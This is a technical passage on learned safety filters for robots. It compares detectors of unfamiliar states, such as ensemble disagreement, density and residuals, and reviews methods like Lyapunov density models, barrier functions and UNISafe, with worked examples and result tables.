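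The builder can also make the first episode harmless by having the obstacles exist only in software, as in the test described earlier. Then r_0 does not have to be safe. With 200 runs of 12 seconds, as in the maze, an episode takes 40 minutes of driving plus the time to return the robot to its starting positions. The builder has to repeat this work after replacing the nominal controller or retraining the model, because κ covers only changes in the margin.

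## Detecting states and predictions the data do not support

Recomputing a margin takes hundreds of runs, and the result describes whole runs on average. During a run, the filter must also check whether any data support each prediction before using it. A detector does this by scoring each prediction and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detectors are most needed for robots that predict from camera images, because hardly anyone can justify a Lipschitz constant for a world model.

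### Four signals

A density detector fits a probability distribution to the recorded states, or to the states and actions together, and raises an alarm where the density is low. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the predictions of several models trained on the same data. The models agree where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit them, but can disagree where there are none. The prediction residual is the difference between a prediction and what then happened.

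When the filter slows the corridor robot at a point that every recorded robot passed at full speed, the state density is high, so it raises no alarm. But the state-action density is low, and the ensemble members will probably disagree about the resulting speed. The residual is not available until the robot has carried out the command.

Only the residual can reveal a heavy box on the robot. The densities and the ensemble's predictions do not change, because they depend only on the familiar inputs and the old training data.

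Data density also doesn't determine whether a prediction is accurate. A model with the right equation can predict well at speeds nobody recorded, and a model that is too simple can predict badly even where data are plentiful. Disagreement among ensemble members is a more direct signal because it compares the predictions themselves, but the members can all make the same mistake.

### Why an unfamiliar scene can produce a familiar latent state

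A world model's encoder, the part that turns an image into a latent state, has learned to represent only the training scenes, so it may represent a new scene as one of them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a maze that was absent from the training data. When the model encodes and then decodes an image of this maze, the agent and the goal are in the right places, but the walls belong to a different maze. A density check on the latent state would find nothing unusual. Comparing the camera image with the decoded one would show the error before the robot moves.

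A model can also predict a familiar latent state after an unfamiliar step. For example, when a simulated car was in an unfamiliar region, the model used by Seo and colleagues predicted that the car would jump out of it into a familiar latent state. Seo and colleagues therefore score the current latent state together with the action, rather than the predicted latent state.

This works only if the current latent state is roughly right. If the encoder has already represented the maze as a different one, the state and action may both look familiar. In tests on a real arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower, the ensemble score stayed below its threshold when the target block had a new colour, and the model remained reliable. Larger visual changes pushed the score above the threshold. Seo and colleagues present these cases as examples but give no detection rate.

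### The ensemble score

Each of the K members in Seo and colleagues' ensemble predicts a normal distribution p_k over the next latent state. Its variance represents the randomness that the member expects in the system itself. The score is

u = H( (1/K) Σ p_k ) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the entropy of the mixture of all the predictions, which grows with both kinds of uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the members, which reflects only the aleatoric part. The difference is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

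Seo and colleagues use the Rényi entropy of order 2, H(p) = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz, because it has an exact formula for a mixture of normal distributions. With other entropies, the computer would have to estimate the first term by sampling, which is slow for a latent state with hundreds of dimensions. For two members that predict a single number with the same standard deviation s and means a distance Δ apart, the formula reduces to

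u = ln( 2 / (1 + exp(−Δ²/4s²)) ).

Suppose two members predict that the robot will move at 0.2 and 0.4 m/s after the same command. On a smooth floor with s = 0.05 m/s, the score is 0.67. On a rough floor with s = 0.2 m/s, it is only 0.12, because noise alone could explain a difference of that size.

The score for K members never exceeds ln K, which is 0.69 for two members and 2.3 for ten. Once the predictions hardly overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the score, so it is useful for triggering an alarm but not for bounding the error. The score can also be negative. It is about −0.95 if two members predict the same mean but standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, so differences in predicted noise can partly cancel differences in predicted means.

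The members are small networks that Seo and colleagues trained on the world model's latent states after training the world model itself. Training several complete world models would take more computation, and the latent states would keep changing while the members learned to predict them. The drawback is that the score measures how well the data determine the small networks' predictions, and the world model's own prediction can be wrong where these networks agree.

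### A threshold that limits false alarms

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by applying split conformal prediction to runs they held out from training, 500 of them for the car. In each run, they found the score that only 5 per cent of the time steps exceed. They then took the ⌈0.95 × 501⌉-th smallest of these 500 values, which is the 476th. There is at least a 95 per cent chance that a new run from the same distribution will have alarms on at most 5 per cent of its steps.

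As with the margin, the calculation uses one value per run. Taking the highest score in each run would give a guarantee that covers every step, but Seo and colleagues found that the resulting threshold was so high that it missed unfamiliar steps.

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit missed alarms. All the calibration runs are familiar, so they do not show how the score behaves on unfamiliar data. A score generated at random, without any input from the robot, would satisfy the same guarantee, and so would a threshold set far too high.

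The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common unfamiliar steps are. If 1 step in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others, only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct. Seo and colleagues argue that a step above the threshold is reliably out of distribution because familiar steps rarely exceed it, but this also requires unfamiliar steps to be common enough. The false-alarm rate may also change once the filter is running, because its interventions produce runs that are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

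### Comparing detectors on a simulated car

Seo and colleagues compared several detectors on a car that had to stay within a strip. The car stayed inside the strip in all 1,000 training runs, so the whole failure region was unfamiliar. For each detector, they trained a safety value function that counts an alarm as a failure, and compared it with the exact solution. The results therefore reflect the safety values learned with each detector, not its alarms alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the safe states and the unsafe states that the value function classifies correctly. The last column gives the share of test runs in which the resulting fallback policy kept the car safe.

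| Detector | Safe states correct | Unsafe states correct | Balanced accuracy | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble score | 93% | 95% | 0.94 | 97% |
| Ensemble score, threshold 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% | 0.71 | – |
| Ensemble score, threshold 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% | 0.90 | – |
| Spread of the members' mean predictions | 88% | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
| State-action density | 98% | 87% | 0.92 | 77% |
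| State density | 99% | 56% | 0.77 | 64% |

State density did worst, as the jumping car would suggest. State-action density came close to the ensemble score in balanced accuracy, but its fallback policy kept the car safe in far fewer runs. Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a fallback policy exploits only the optimistic ones, where the value function rates an unsafe state as safe. This happened for 13 per cent of unsafe states with state-action density and 5 per cent with the ensemble score.

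The simple spread of the mean predictions did almost as well as the entropy score. The car's motion has no randomness, so there was little aleatoric uncertainty to separate out.

Raising the threshold by 0.3 let more than half of the unsafe states pass as safe, although the false-alarm guarantee still held. Lowering it by the same amount reduced accuracy on the safe states by only 8 percentage points. The upper limit on the score may explain part of this difference. If most unfamiliar steps score close to the maximum, a threshold slightly above their scores misses nearly all of them. A builder who is unsure of the threshold should therefore choose a lower value.

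### Disagreement over many imagined steps

A latent filter's value function and fallback policy learn from imagined rollouts, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks prediction error over such rollouts. They used four simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged body run. For each task, they trained the world model five times with different random seeds and added an ensemble of five networks that predict one step ahead.

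Each trained model predicted 50 steps from its ten starting states with the lowest disagreement (familiar) and its ten with the highest (unfamiliar). The same actions were then run in the simulator, and the predicted body positions were compared with the simulated ones. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and soon fell to the familiar level, although the error kept growing.

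The rollouts seem to drift back towards latent states that the training data cover well. When Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions, an unfamiliar rollout joined the paths that were common in training. They describe this as an observation, not proof of a mechanism. In an ensemble that predicted joint positions and speeds directly, unfamiliar rollouts became unstable and disagreement remained high. Good results with low-dimensional models are therefore weak evidence that disagreement will work for a world model.

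The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards, probably because the robot performed well in the familiar states. A safety filter could have the same problem if most of the recorded data come from safe behaviour, because a rollout that drifts back to states in those data will look safe.

When the model received a new image at every step, the error from unfamiliar starts fell. Disagreement about a single step from an observed state can therefore still be useful, and a latent filter uses it this way when it checks a proposed action. For longer rollouts, the builder should keep the highest disagreement along the path, because disagreement may drop again before the end. Even the highest value won't reveal an error that builds up slowly from a familiar start.

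Disagreement among models can also fail to track their errors over short horizons if the actions are unusual. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared the disagreement among five world models of a simulated running robot with their errors. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.03 when they were random. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A fallback policy's actions also differ from the nominal controller's, though they aren't random, so a builder should measure this correlation separately on intervened steps.

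Combining signals did not reliably help. For the same five models, averaging disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly. When Vakalis applied the same average to two other kinds of world model, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.76 in one and from 0.42 to 0.39 in the other. Distance alone did worse, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.14.

### A good ranking with the wrong size

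Disagreement can rank errors well and still badly understate their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble that predicts the low-dimensional state of a four-legged robot. Over 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. If the ensemble's spread had the right size and the errors were normally distributed, about 68 per cent of the errors would be smaller than the spread. The actual share was only 16 per cent for a single step and 4.6 per cent over 100 steps.

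A builder who used this spread as the margin r would therefore make the margin much too small. To reach 68 per cent, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 for one step and by 31 for 100 steps, so no single correction factor works for both.

Part of the cause is that each of the five members shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others, so their disagreement cannot reveal errors in the shared part. The published code also gives every member the average prediction as its next input, which prevents their differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

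Singh also fitted a separate correction factor for each number of steps on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought coverage close to 68 per cent, but over 100 steps only 84 per cent of the errors were within twice the corrected spread, compared with 95 per cent for a normal distribution. Very large errors, which matter most for a safety filter, were more common than the correction allowed for. Results were mixed on episodes that were not in a model's training data. All the data came from one robot with one gait.

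### When the dynamics change

*When World Models Lie* reports a test in which the inputs stay familiar but the dynamics change. The researchers trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across many positions and headings, the score did not differ noticeably between the inside and outside of the zone.

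All the members had learned the old speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. More data from the old dynamics would probably have brought their predictions even closer together. The residual was the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computed from the next image. It rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

The researchers also tested a score that compares the safety value of an action with a new estimate made one step later. The score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because both values came from the same wrong model. On a real robot arm, the ensemble score responded to an unusually forceful throw but not to delayed camera images. A filter that reacts to the residual did better with the delayed images.

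A residual in latent space can miss an error that matters for safety, because it weights every part of the latent state equally. In three world models of a running robot, Vakalis found that the predicted effects of actions on the whole latent state pointed in roughly the right direction. But the predicted effects on the part that encodes the robot's speed were 1.7 to 2.6 times too strong, and their directions were nearly unrelated to the correct ones. Where possible, the builder should also compute the residual for the quantity in the safety condition, such as the distance to an obstacle.

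### Signals from the world model's own predictions

Some detectors examine the predicted latent state for signs that the model has made something up. Hansen and Wang tested three signals on a world model with 350 million parameters, which they had trained on 200 simulated tasks:

- **Round-trip error:** decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again and measure how far the latent state has moved.
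- **Instability:** the model produces a prediction by removing noise in several steps, so measure how much its estimate still changes in the later ones.
- **Variation between samples:** repeat the prediction with different starting noise and measure the spread.

All three signals are available before the robot acts and need no labels or extra training. They also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error in the predicted video.

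Hansen and Wang also tested whether the signals identify tasks on which the predicted video was no better than repeating the last frame. They measured this by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. The three signals scored 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the distance to the nearest training examples. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, so the signals added little for this kind of failure. Because Hansen and Wang combined the results by task, a signal with a high AUROC can identify difficult tasks, but not necessarily the moment when a prediction fails.

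The signals had a clearer advantage in finding tasks on which the model largely ignored the action, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for motion and 0.81 for distance. This failure is especially serious for a safety filter, because the model predicts almost the same outcome whether the robot brakes or drives on. A builder can test for it before deployment by swapping actions between recorded examples. Hansen and Wang count the action as ignored if the swap raises the prediction error by less than 10 per cent.

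They conclude that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their experiments support this for systems whose dynamics stay the same. The slippery car shows that a model can also be wrong in places its training data covered well.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate detector on real transitions. It adds random noise to the true next latent state and trains a network to recover the original, given the current state. The score for a world model's prediction is the size of the correction the network makes to it. A large correction means the prediction is far from anything that could follow the current state. The network also indicates which parts of the image are wrong.

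On two simulated navigation tasks, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a density detector that fits a single normal distribution. These scores are well above chance but too low for the detector to be a filter's only protection.

The method also cannot detect a prediction that is possible but wrong. If the model predicts that the robot will slow to 1.8 m/s and it only slows to 1.85, both speeds are ordinary. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to catch such errors by inferring the action from the predicted transition and comparing it with the action the robot took. The AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The world model had used the action to make its prediction, so even its wrong predictions were consistent with that action.

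### Which signal arrives in time

| Failure | Most useful signal | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar action in a familiar state | Ensemble disagreement or state-action density | Before the action |
| Encoder replaces a new scene with a familiar one | Difference between the camera image and the decoded image | Before the action |
| Imagined rollout leaves the data and drifts back | Highest disagreement along the rollout | Before the action, if the first unfamiliar step raises an alarm |
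| Model predicts a scene that cannot occur | Round-trip error or MEND | Before the action |
| Dynamics have changed | Residual | After the first affected action |
| Members agree on a possible but wrong outcome | Residual | After the action |

An early alarm is useful only if the filter has a better action available, so Seo and colleagues also score the fallback policy's action. If that score exceeds the threshold too, the system halts and requests human help. Halting suits a robot arm that can hold still, but stopping a moving vehicle is an action whose outcome the model may predict badly.

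The residual can appear too late to prevent harm. Suppose the corridor robot drives at 2 m/s with a heavy box that reduces its braking deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², and the filter has no margin. The robot starts to brake 1.1 m from the obstacle because the model predicts that it can stop in 1 m. After the first control cycle of 0.1 s, the robot is moving at 1.85 m/s instead of the predicted 1.8, so the residual is 0.05 m/s. But the robot needs 1.33 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s.

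The residual may have looked normal while the robot was cruising, because it only measures errors for actions the robot takes. A brief brake test 3 m from the obstacle would have produced the same residual while the robot still had room to stop.

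## Building filters that avoid unsupported states

By the time a detector raises an alarm, the robot may have no safe action left whose outcome the model can predict. Some filters therefore steer the robot away from unsupported states in advance, just as they steer it away from collisions.

### Why a density threshold at each step is not enough

The simplest rule rejects any action whose state-action density is below a threshold. Suppose the corridor robot's recordings contain no braking harder than 1 m/s², although its brakes can manage 2 m/s². In some recordings, the robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and the operator switches off logging when it is 1.5 m away. In the others, it brakes gently and stops in time. Driving at 2 m/s is then well supported up to 1.5 m from the wall, so the rule allows it, even though the robot needs 2 m to stop at 1 m/s². From 1.5 m, it can only brake harder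 than in any recording or hit the wall, and the data include neither. To stay within its data, the robot has to start braking 2 m from the wall, but the rule doesn't make it do so because the density of driving on is still high there.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, prove that planning a fixed number of steps ahead does not solve this. In their example, the state is a whole number that starts at 0, each action adds a whole number to it, and the planner's objective favors large positive actions. For a planner that plans 10 steps ahead, the data consist of 22 equally common cases. Ten are single steps left, from 0 down to −10, and one stays at −10. Ten more are single steps right, from 0 up to 10. The last is a random action at 10, spread over, say, 100 possible values.

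Each of the first 21 cases has a probability of about 4.5 per cent, but each action at position 10 has a probability of only 0.045 per cent. A threshold of 4 per cent allows ten steps to the right, so the planner takes the first one. After that, the only recorded action at each position is another step to the right, until the system reaches position 10, where every action is below the threshold. The planner fails even with the exact dynamics and the exact data distribution. A longer horizon would reveal this dead end, but Kang and colleagues can construct such a dataset for any horizon, and longer plans take more computation and accumulate more model error.

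### Lyapunov density models

Kang and colleagues' solution is to give each state and action a number that accounts for the whole future:

G(s₀,a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t,a_t)

P is the density of the training data, so −log P is large where data are scarce. Taking the maximum along a path finds its worst-covered step, and taking the minimum across paths finds the path whose worst step is best covered. Therefore, e^(−G) is the lowest density the system encounters if it makes the best choices from then on. In the example, e^(−G) is 4.5 per cent for the first step to the left and 0.045 per cent for the first step to the right, so a filter that requires at least 4 per cent goes left.

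If an action satisfies G ≤ −log c, the next state has at least one action that also satisfies it, so the system can stay at or above density c forever. The name comes from control Lyapunov functions, where there is likewise always an action that keeps the value from rising.

G also satisfies a recursion:

G(s,a) = max{ −log P(s,a), min over a′ of G(f(s,a),a′) }

G has the same form as the safety value function, except that the sign is reversed and log P replaces the failure margin ℓ, so similar reinforcement learning methods can compute it. Kang and colleagues first fit a neural network to the density, then learn G together with a policy that chooses the action with the lowest G. This second step needs no dynamics model because the recorded transitions include the next states.

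Learning weakens the guarantee. Kang and colleagues multiply future values by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which limits the density they can guarantee after t steps to at most c raised to the power γ^(−t). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, this limit falls to about 0.0000034 after 100 steps, before any allowance for learning errors. Moving γ closer to 1 slows the decline, but their bound on the learning error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). They show that γ can equal 1 for some systems, such as stable ones.

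How much freedom the filter leaves depends on the data. Kang and colleagues computed G exactly for a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards unless a controller acts on it. When the data came from small random actions, the system could stay at high density only in a tiny region around the centre, because the data contained few actions strong enough to bring it back. With data from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, it could stay in most of the high-density region. Data collected for such a filter should therefore include recoveries as well as ordinary driving.

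Kang and colleagues constrained a planner with G on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopping robot, landing a spacecraft and controlling a patient's blood sugar. The planner did better with this constraint than with a limit on density or ensemble disagreement, and it rarely succeeded with no constraint. Results depended heavily on the threshold. The hopping robot fell over with a low threshold, reached its goal with a medium one and stood still with a high one.

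G measures only support. If the recordings contain many crashes, crashing is well supported, and G permits it.

### In-distribution barrier functions

If every demonstration is safe, staying near the data also keeps the robot away from danger. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train a barrier function from safe demonstrations alone. The demonstrations must not contain states from which failure is unavoidable. The method also works with camera images because it learns a latent state and a dynamics model that is affine in the action.

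The training loss has three terms. The first penalises the barrier function B if it is not clearly positive at recorded states, and the second penalises B if it is not clearly negative at a set of artificial "unsafe" states. The third penalises B if a recorded action violates the barrier condition, so that the finished filter will allow what the demonstrators did. B accounts for future steps through the barrier condition, which limits how fast B may fall, rather than through a recursion over those steps, as a Lyapunov density model does.

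Finding the artificial states is difficult because nobody has recorded any failures. The method trains a second network to imitate the demonstrators, then tries random actions from the recorded states. If an action has low density under the imitating network, the method labels the resulting state unsafe. But an unusual action can lead to an ordinary state. If a robot swerves from one recorded path onto another, it reaches a state that other recordings cover well, and the loss then pushes B both up and down at that state.

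Castañeda and colleagues report that their filter substantially reduced distribution shift and improved safety on two simulated tasks with camera images. Later work also aims to learn a filter that avoids unfamiliar states, but adds examples of failure.

### Conservative barrier functions

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train on recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour, with each state labelled. They avoid having to classify states as unfamiliar. From each safe recorded state, they try random actions in the learned dynamics model and add a penalty on B at the predicted next states:

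τ ln Σ exp(B(x′)/τ)

This is a smooth approximation of the maximum, and it gets closer as τ shrinks. Training therefore pushes B down hardest at the states where it is highest. If two predicted states have B = 0.8 and 0.2 and τ = 0.1, more than 99 per cent of the push falls on the first. The other parts of the loss push B back up only at recorded safe states, so B should end up lower at unfamiliar ones. Tabbara and Sibai adapted the idea from conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from a fixed dataset.

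They compared the result with an ordinary learned barrier function and an in-distribution one. In the navigation tasks, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle, using either its position or an overhead image. In the other two tasks, a simulated swimmer and a hopper had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and a cost of 1 or more counted as unsafe. The navigation figures below are averaged over the two nominal controllers that imitated the recordings, and the costs over five controllers.

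| Filter | Collisions, position | Collisions, images | Goal reached, images | Swimmer cost | Hopper cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 29% | 95% | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary barrier function | 0% | 11% | 73% | 2.34 | 0.39 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 2% | 12% | 97% | 5.10 | 2.23 |
| Conservative barrier function | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The ordinary barrier function made the swimmer less safe than it was without a filter. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the distribution shift may have been larger in the swimmer task. The conservative version cut the swimmer's average cost by 60 per cent and its reward by about 6 per cent. Even with this version, one of the five controllers remained unsafe, with a cost above 1 in both tasks.

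When the in-distribution barrier function used positions, the robot reached its goal in only 9 per cent of runs. The recorded paths in this task lay close together, so many of the states the function labelled unsafe overlapped with safe recordings. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to this method, because Tabbara and Sibai trained all three methods with the same general settings and found that this one often needs retuning when its density threshold changes.

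A third navigation controller steered straight for the goal, which tests the filter harder. With images, it collided in 80 per cent of runs with the in-distribution filter, 20 per cent with the ordinary one and 4 per cent with the conservative one.

Tabbara and Sibai give no formal guarantee. The extra penalty also relies on the learned model to predict where random actions lead, and the model has the least data about these actions. If the model wrongly predicts that an action leads to a familiar state, the penalty lowers B in the wrong place.

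### Counting uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues add uncertainty to the latent safety filter directly. Their filter, UNISafe, extends the latent state z with a number u, the ensemble score of the step that led to it. A state counts as a failure if the classifier recognises a failure or if u is above the calibrated threshold ε. The margin function becomes

ℓ̃(z,u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive number that sets how heavily excess uncertainty counts. The minimum is negative if either term is negative, so the new failure set is the union of the known failures and the unsupported steps. Seo and colleagues then compute the safety value V as before, with ℓ̃ in place of ℓ.

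This handles the case of the simulated car that jumped out of an unfamiliar region and landed somewhere safe. Suppose ε = 0.4, κ = 1 and the classifier gives a margin of 0.5 throughout. The step into the region has u = 0.9, so its margin is −0.5. After the jump, u falls to 0.1 and the margin rises to 0.3. Since V depends on the lowest margin along the path, the safe landing does not cancel the unsupported step. If every available path contains such a step, V is negative before the car reaches it, so the filter intervenes while the car is still in familiar states.

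Seo and colleagues learn V and the fallback policy inside the world model, using imagined trajectories that start from recorded states and run for up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for a robot arm. At run time, the filter checks the value of the predicted next state, as the plain latent filter does, and also switches to the fallback policy if the proposed action's score exceeds ε.

An experiment with the simulated car shows when the extra term helps. The training data contained 1,000 careful runs that never entered a state where a collision was unavoidable, plus a varying number of random runs, some of which did. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

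| Random runs | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain latent filter | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random runs, about 7 per cent of the recorded states were failures, and the plain filter did as well as the one with the uncertainty term. So the term makes up for missing examples of failure and adds little once there are enough. With 50 runs, it also made little difference from most starting states. The fallback policy kept the car safe in 97 per cent of starts with the term and 98 per cent without it. But in 181 difficult starts, where the car was heading towards the obstacle, the term raised the figure from 63 to 82 per cent.

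### Block plucking and Jenga

In the main simulated test, a robot arm with two cameras had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs of the nominal controller, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts. Unfinished runs reached the time limit without success or failure. Model error is the world model's average training loss on the test runs, which indicates how unfamiliar they were to the model.

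| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% | 59.3 |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% | 60.2 |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% | 46.9 |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% | 43.1 |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% | 39.1 |
| UNISafe with a density model | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% | 41.4 |

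The plain filter prevented about a quarter of the failures but left the model error unchanged. UNISafe halved the failures and reduced the model error by 27 per cent, so its interventions kept the arm closer to the data.

The variant that used total uncertainty had the fewest failures, but its lead over UNISafe is small enough to be due to chance. It does not separate noise in the system from lack of data, so it also avoided steps that were merely noisy. It intervened on half of all steps and succeeded less often than the arm did with no filter. Among the runs that finished, 25 per cent failed with this variant and 22 per cent with UNISafe, so its lower overall failure rate comes from leaving more runs unfinished.

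The filter trained only on successful runs treats every failure as unfamiliar, much as in-distribution barrier functions do. It had almost the same success rate as UNISafe but more failures. The comparison is not exact because this filter had only 1,500 training runs.

Seo and colleagues repeated the test with a nominal controller that imitated 200 safe runs. Without a filter, it failed in 44 per cent of runs. The plain latent filter raised this to 51 per cent. UNISafe reduced it to 15 per cent but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished. They also tested a controller trained with a reward penalty for uncertain steps. It still failed in 63 per cent of runs, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26 per cent, with 33 per cent unfinished. The penalty therefore did not remove the need for a filter that treats uncertainty as failure.

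Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real robot arm that pulled a block out of a Jenga tower. They trained the world model on 720 recorded runs, 90 of them failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, with a filter checking each action. The tower collapsed in 82 per cent of the replays with the plain filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter value threshold (0.2 instead of 0.05) because its safety values were too high overall.

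This large difference was measured on real hardware. But the test replayed a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a person or a learned controller would respond to each correction and might run into new trouble. The results also do not include how many blocks the arm removed, so it is unclear whether UNISafe avoided collapses partly by failing to remove blocks.

### Planning only where the models agree

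A predictive filter can restrict its plans to states where its model's estimated uncertainty is low. Wabersich and Zeilinger built a filter that does this. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. Neural networks handle large datasets better than the models such filters usually use.

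For each state and action, Frauenknecht and colleagues compare the noise with the disagreement. If the state is a single number, the measure is

certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

The certainty is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when they disagree by much more than the noise. With several state variables, it is calculated using a matrix version of the formula and averaged over the variables. Every step of a plan must have a certainty of at least ξ, a threshold the builder chooses.

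Suppose the networks' predictions of the robot's speed have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. On a smooth floor with noise of 0.05 m/s, the certainty is 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. On a rough floor with noise of 0.2 m/s, it is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. With ξ = 0.5, the filter would avoid this command on the smooth floor and allow it on the rough one, even though the networks disagree by the same amount on both. A builder who cares about the absolute model error needs a separate limit on it.

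The filter surrounds its plan with a tube that allows for noise and for the error from linearizing the dynamics. The whole tube must satisfy the safety constraints and the certainty limit. At the end of the plan, the tube must lie inside a terminal set whose controller uses only actions that the data cover. This requirement avoids the dead end in Kang and colleagues' example. If the terminal set there is position −10, no plan that begins with a step right can end in it, so the filter goes left.

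Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that wherever certainty is high enough, the networks' average prediction is exactly right and their noise estimates are not too small. The first assumption is strong because the networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong, as they did when the simulated car drove onto a slippery zone that was missing from its data.

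To check the proof, they simulated a pole balancing on a cart 100,000 times with known constants, and every run stayed inside the tube. They then used the filter while a controller learned three tasks by trial and error: swinging a pendulum, balancing the pole and flying a simulated drone with 12 state variables. Their filter led to fewer constraint violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter that had no certainty limit, especially with the pole and the drone. The controllers earned about as much reward as they did without a filter.

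In the learning experiments, however, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the tube, left out feedback along the plan, and did not account for how certainty varies within the tube. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantee. Their optimisation problem is also slow to solve, and they leave real-time operation and hardware tests to future work.

### The cost of treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

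A filter that avoids unsupported states will refuse some harmless actions, because a state can be missing from the training data and still be safe. In Seo and colleagues' car experiment, the car could safely avoid the obstacle by driving out of the area covered by the training images, so the researchers used its true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot that sees only camera images does not have that information, though a builder who knows that part of a building is empty could make a similar exception by hand.

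The usual defence of avoiding unsupported states is that a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, and that more data will reduce the false alarms. This holds for a robot arm that can pause above a table, but it is less convincing for a drone, which has to keep flying, or for a delivery robot that blocks a doorway each time it meets something new.

Even when pausing is safe, a filter can reduce failures just by stopping the robot from doing its task. The hopping robot that stood still never fell, and UNISafe also stalled in some later tests. A builder should report unfinished runs next to failures and compare filters at similar task completion rates. Adjusting the threshold can partly control this trade-off, but no setting helps if the only route to the goal crosses an unsupported region. In that case, Srinivasan and colleagues' planner, which widens its error bound in such a region,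 is the better choice.

### When the only safe action is unsupported

In an emergency, the safe action may be missing from the training data. The corridor robot, 1.5 m from the wall, can still stop by braking at 2 m/s², but its data contain only gentle braking. UNISafe counts both the crash and the hard braking as failures, and the fallback policy picks whichever has the higher value. Suppose the crash has a margin of −0.5 and the score for hard braking exceeds ε by 0.3. Hard braking then has a margin of −0.3 if κ = 1, so the robot brakes, but −0.6 if κ = 2, so it drives into the wall. κ therefore sets how heavily the filter penalizes an unknown outcome relative to a known accident, and the builder should choose it with such cases in mind.

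A filter can make these emergencies rarer by looking ahead. If it plans to brake only gently, it starts to slow the robot 2 m from the wall and never needs to brake harder. This works if the filter can predict the danger in time. It cannot predict that a person will step out from behind a door, and the robot then needs its full braking force. The builder can prepare for this by recording hard braking in front of software obstacles, so that the data supports the emergency action before the filter needs it.

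### An avoidance rule learned from the same data

The density model, the ensemble and the safety value all come from the same recordings as the dynamics model, so they may be wrong in the same places. If the ensemble gives an unfamiliar step a low uncertainty score, UNISafe treats the step as supported, and the fallback policy may steer toward it because the predicted outcome looks good. Seo and colleagues guarantee a limit on false alarms for familiar data but offer no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

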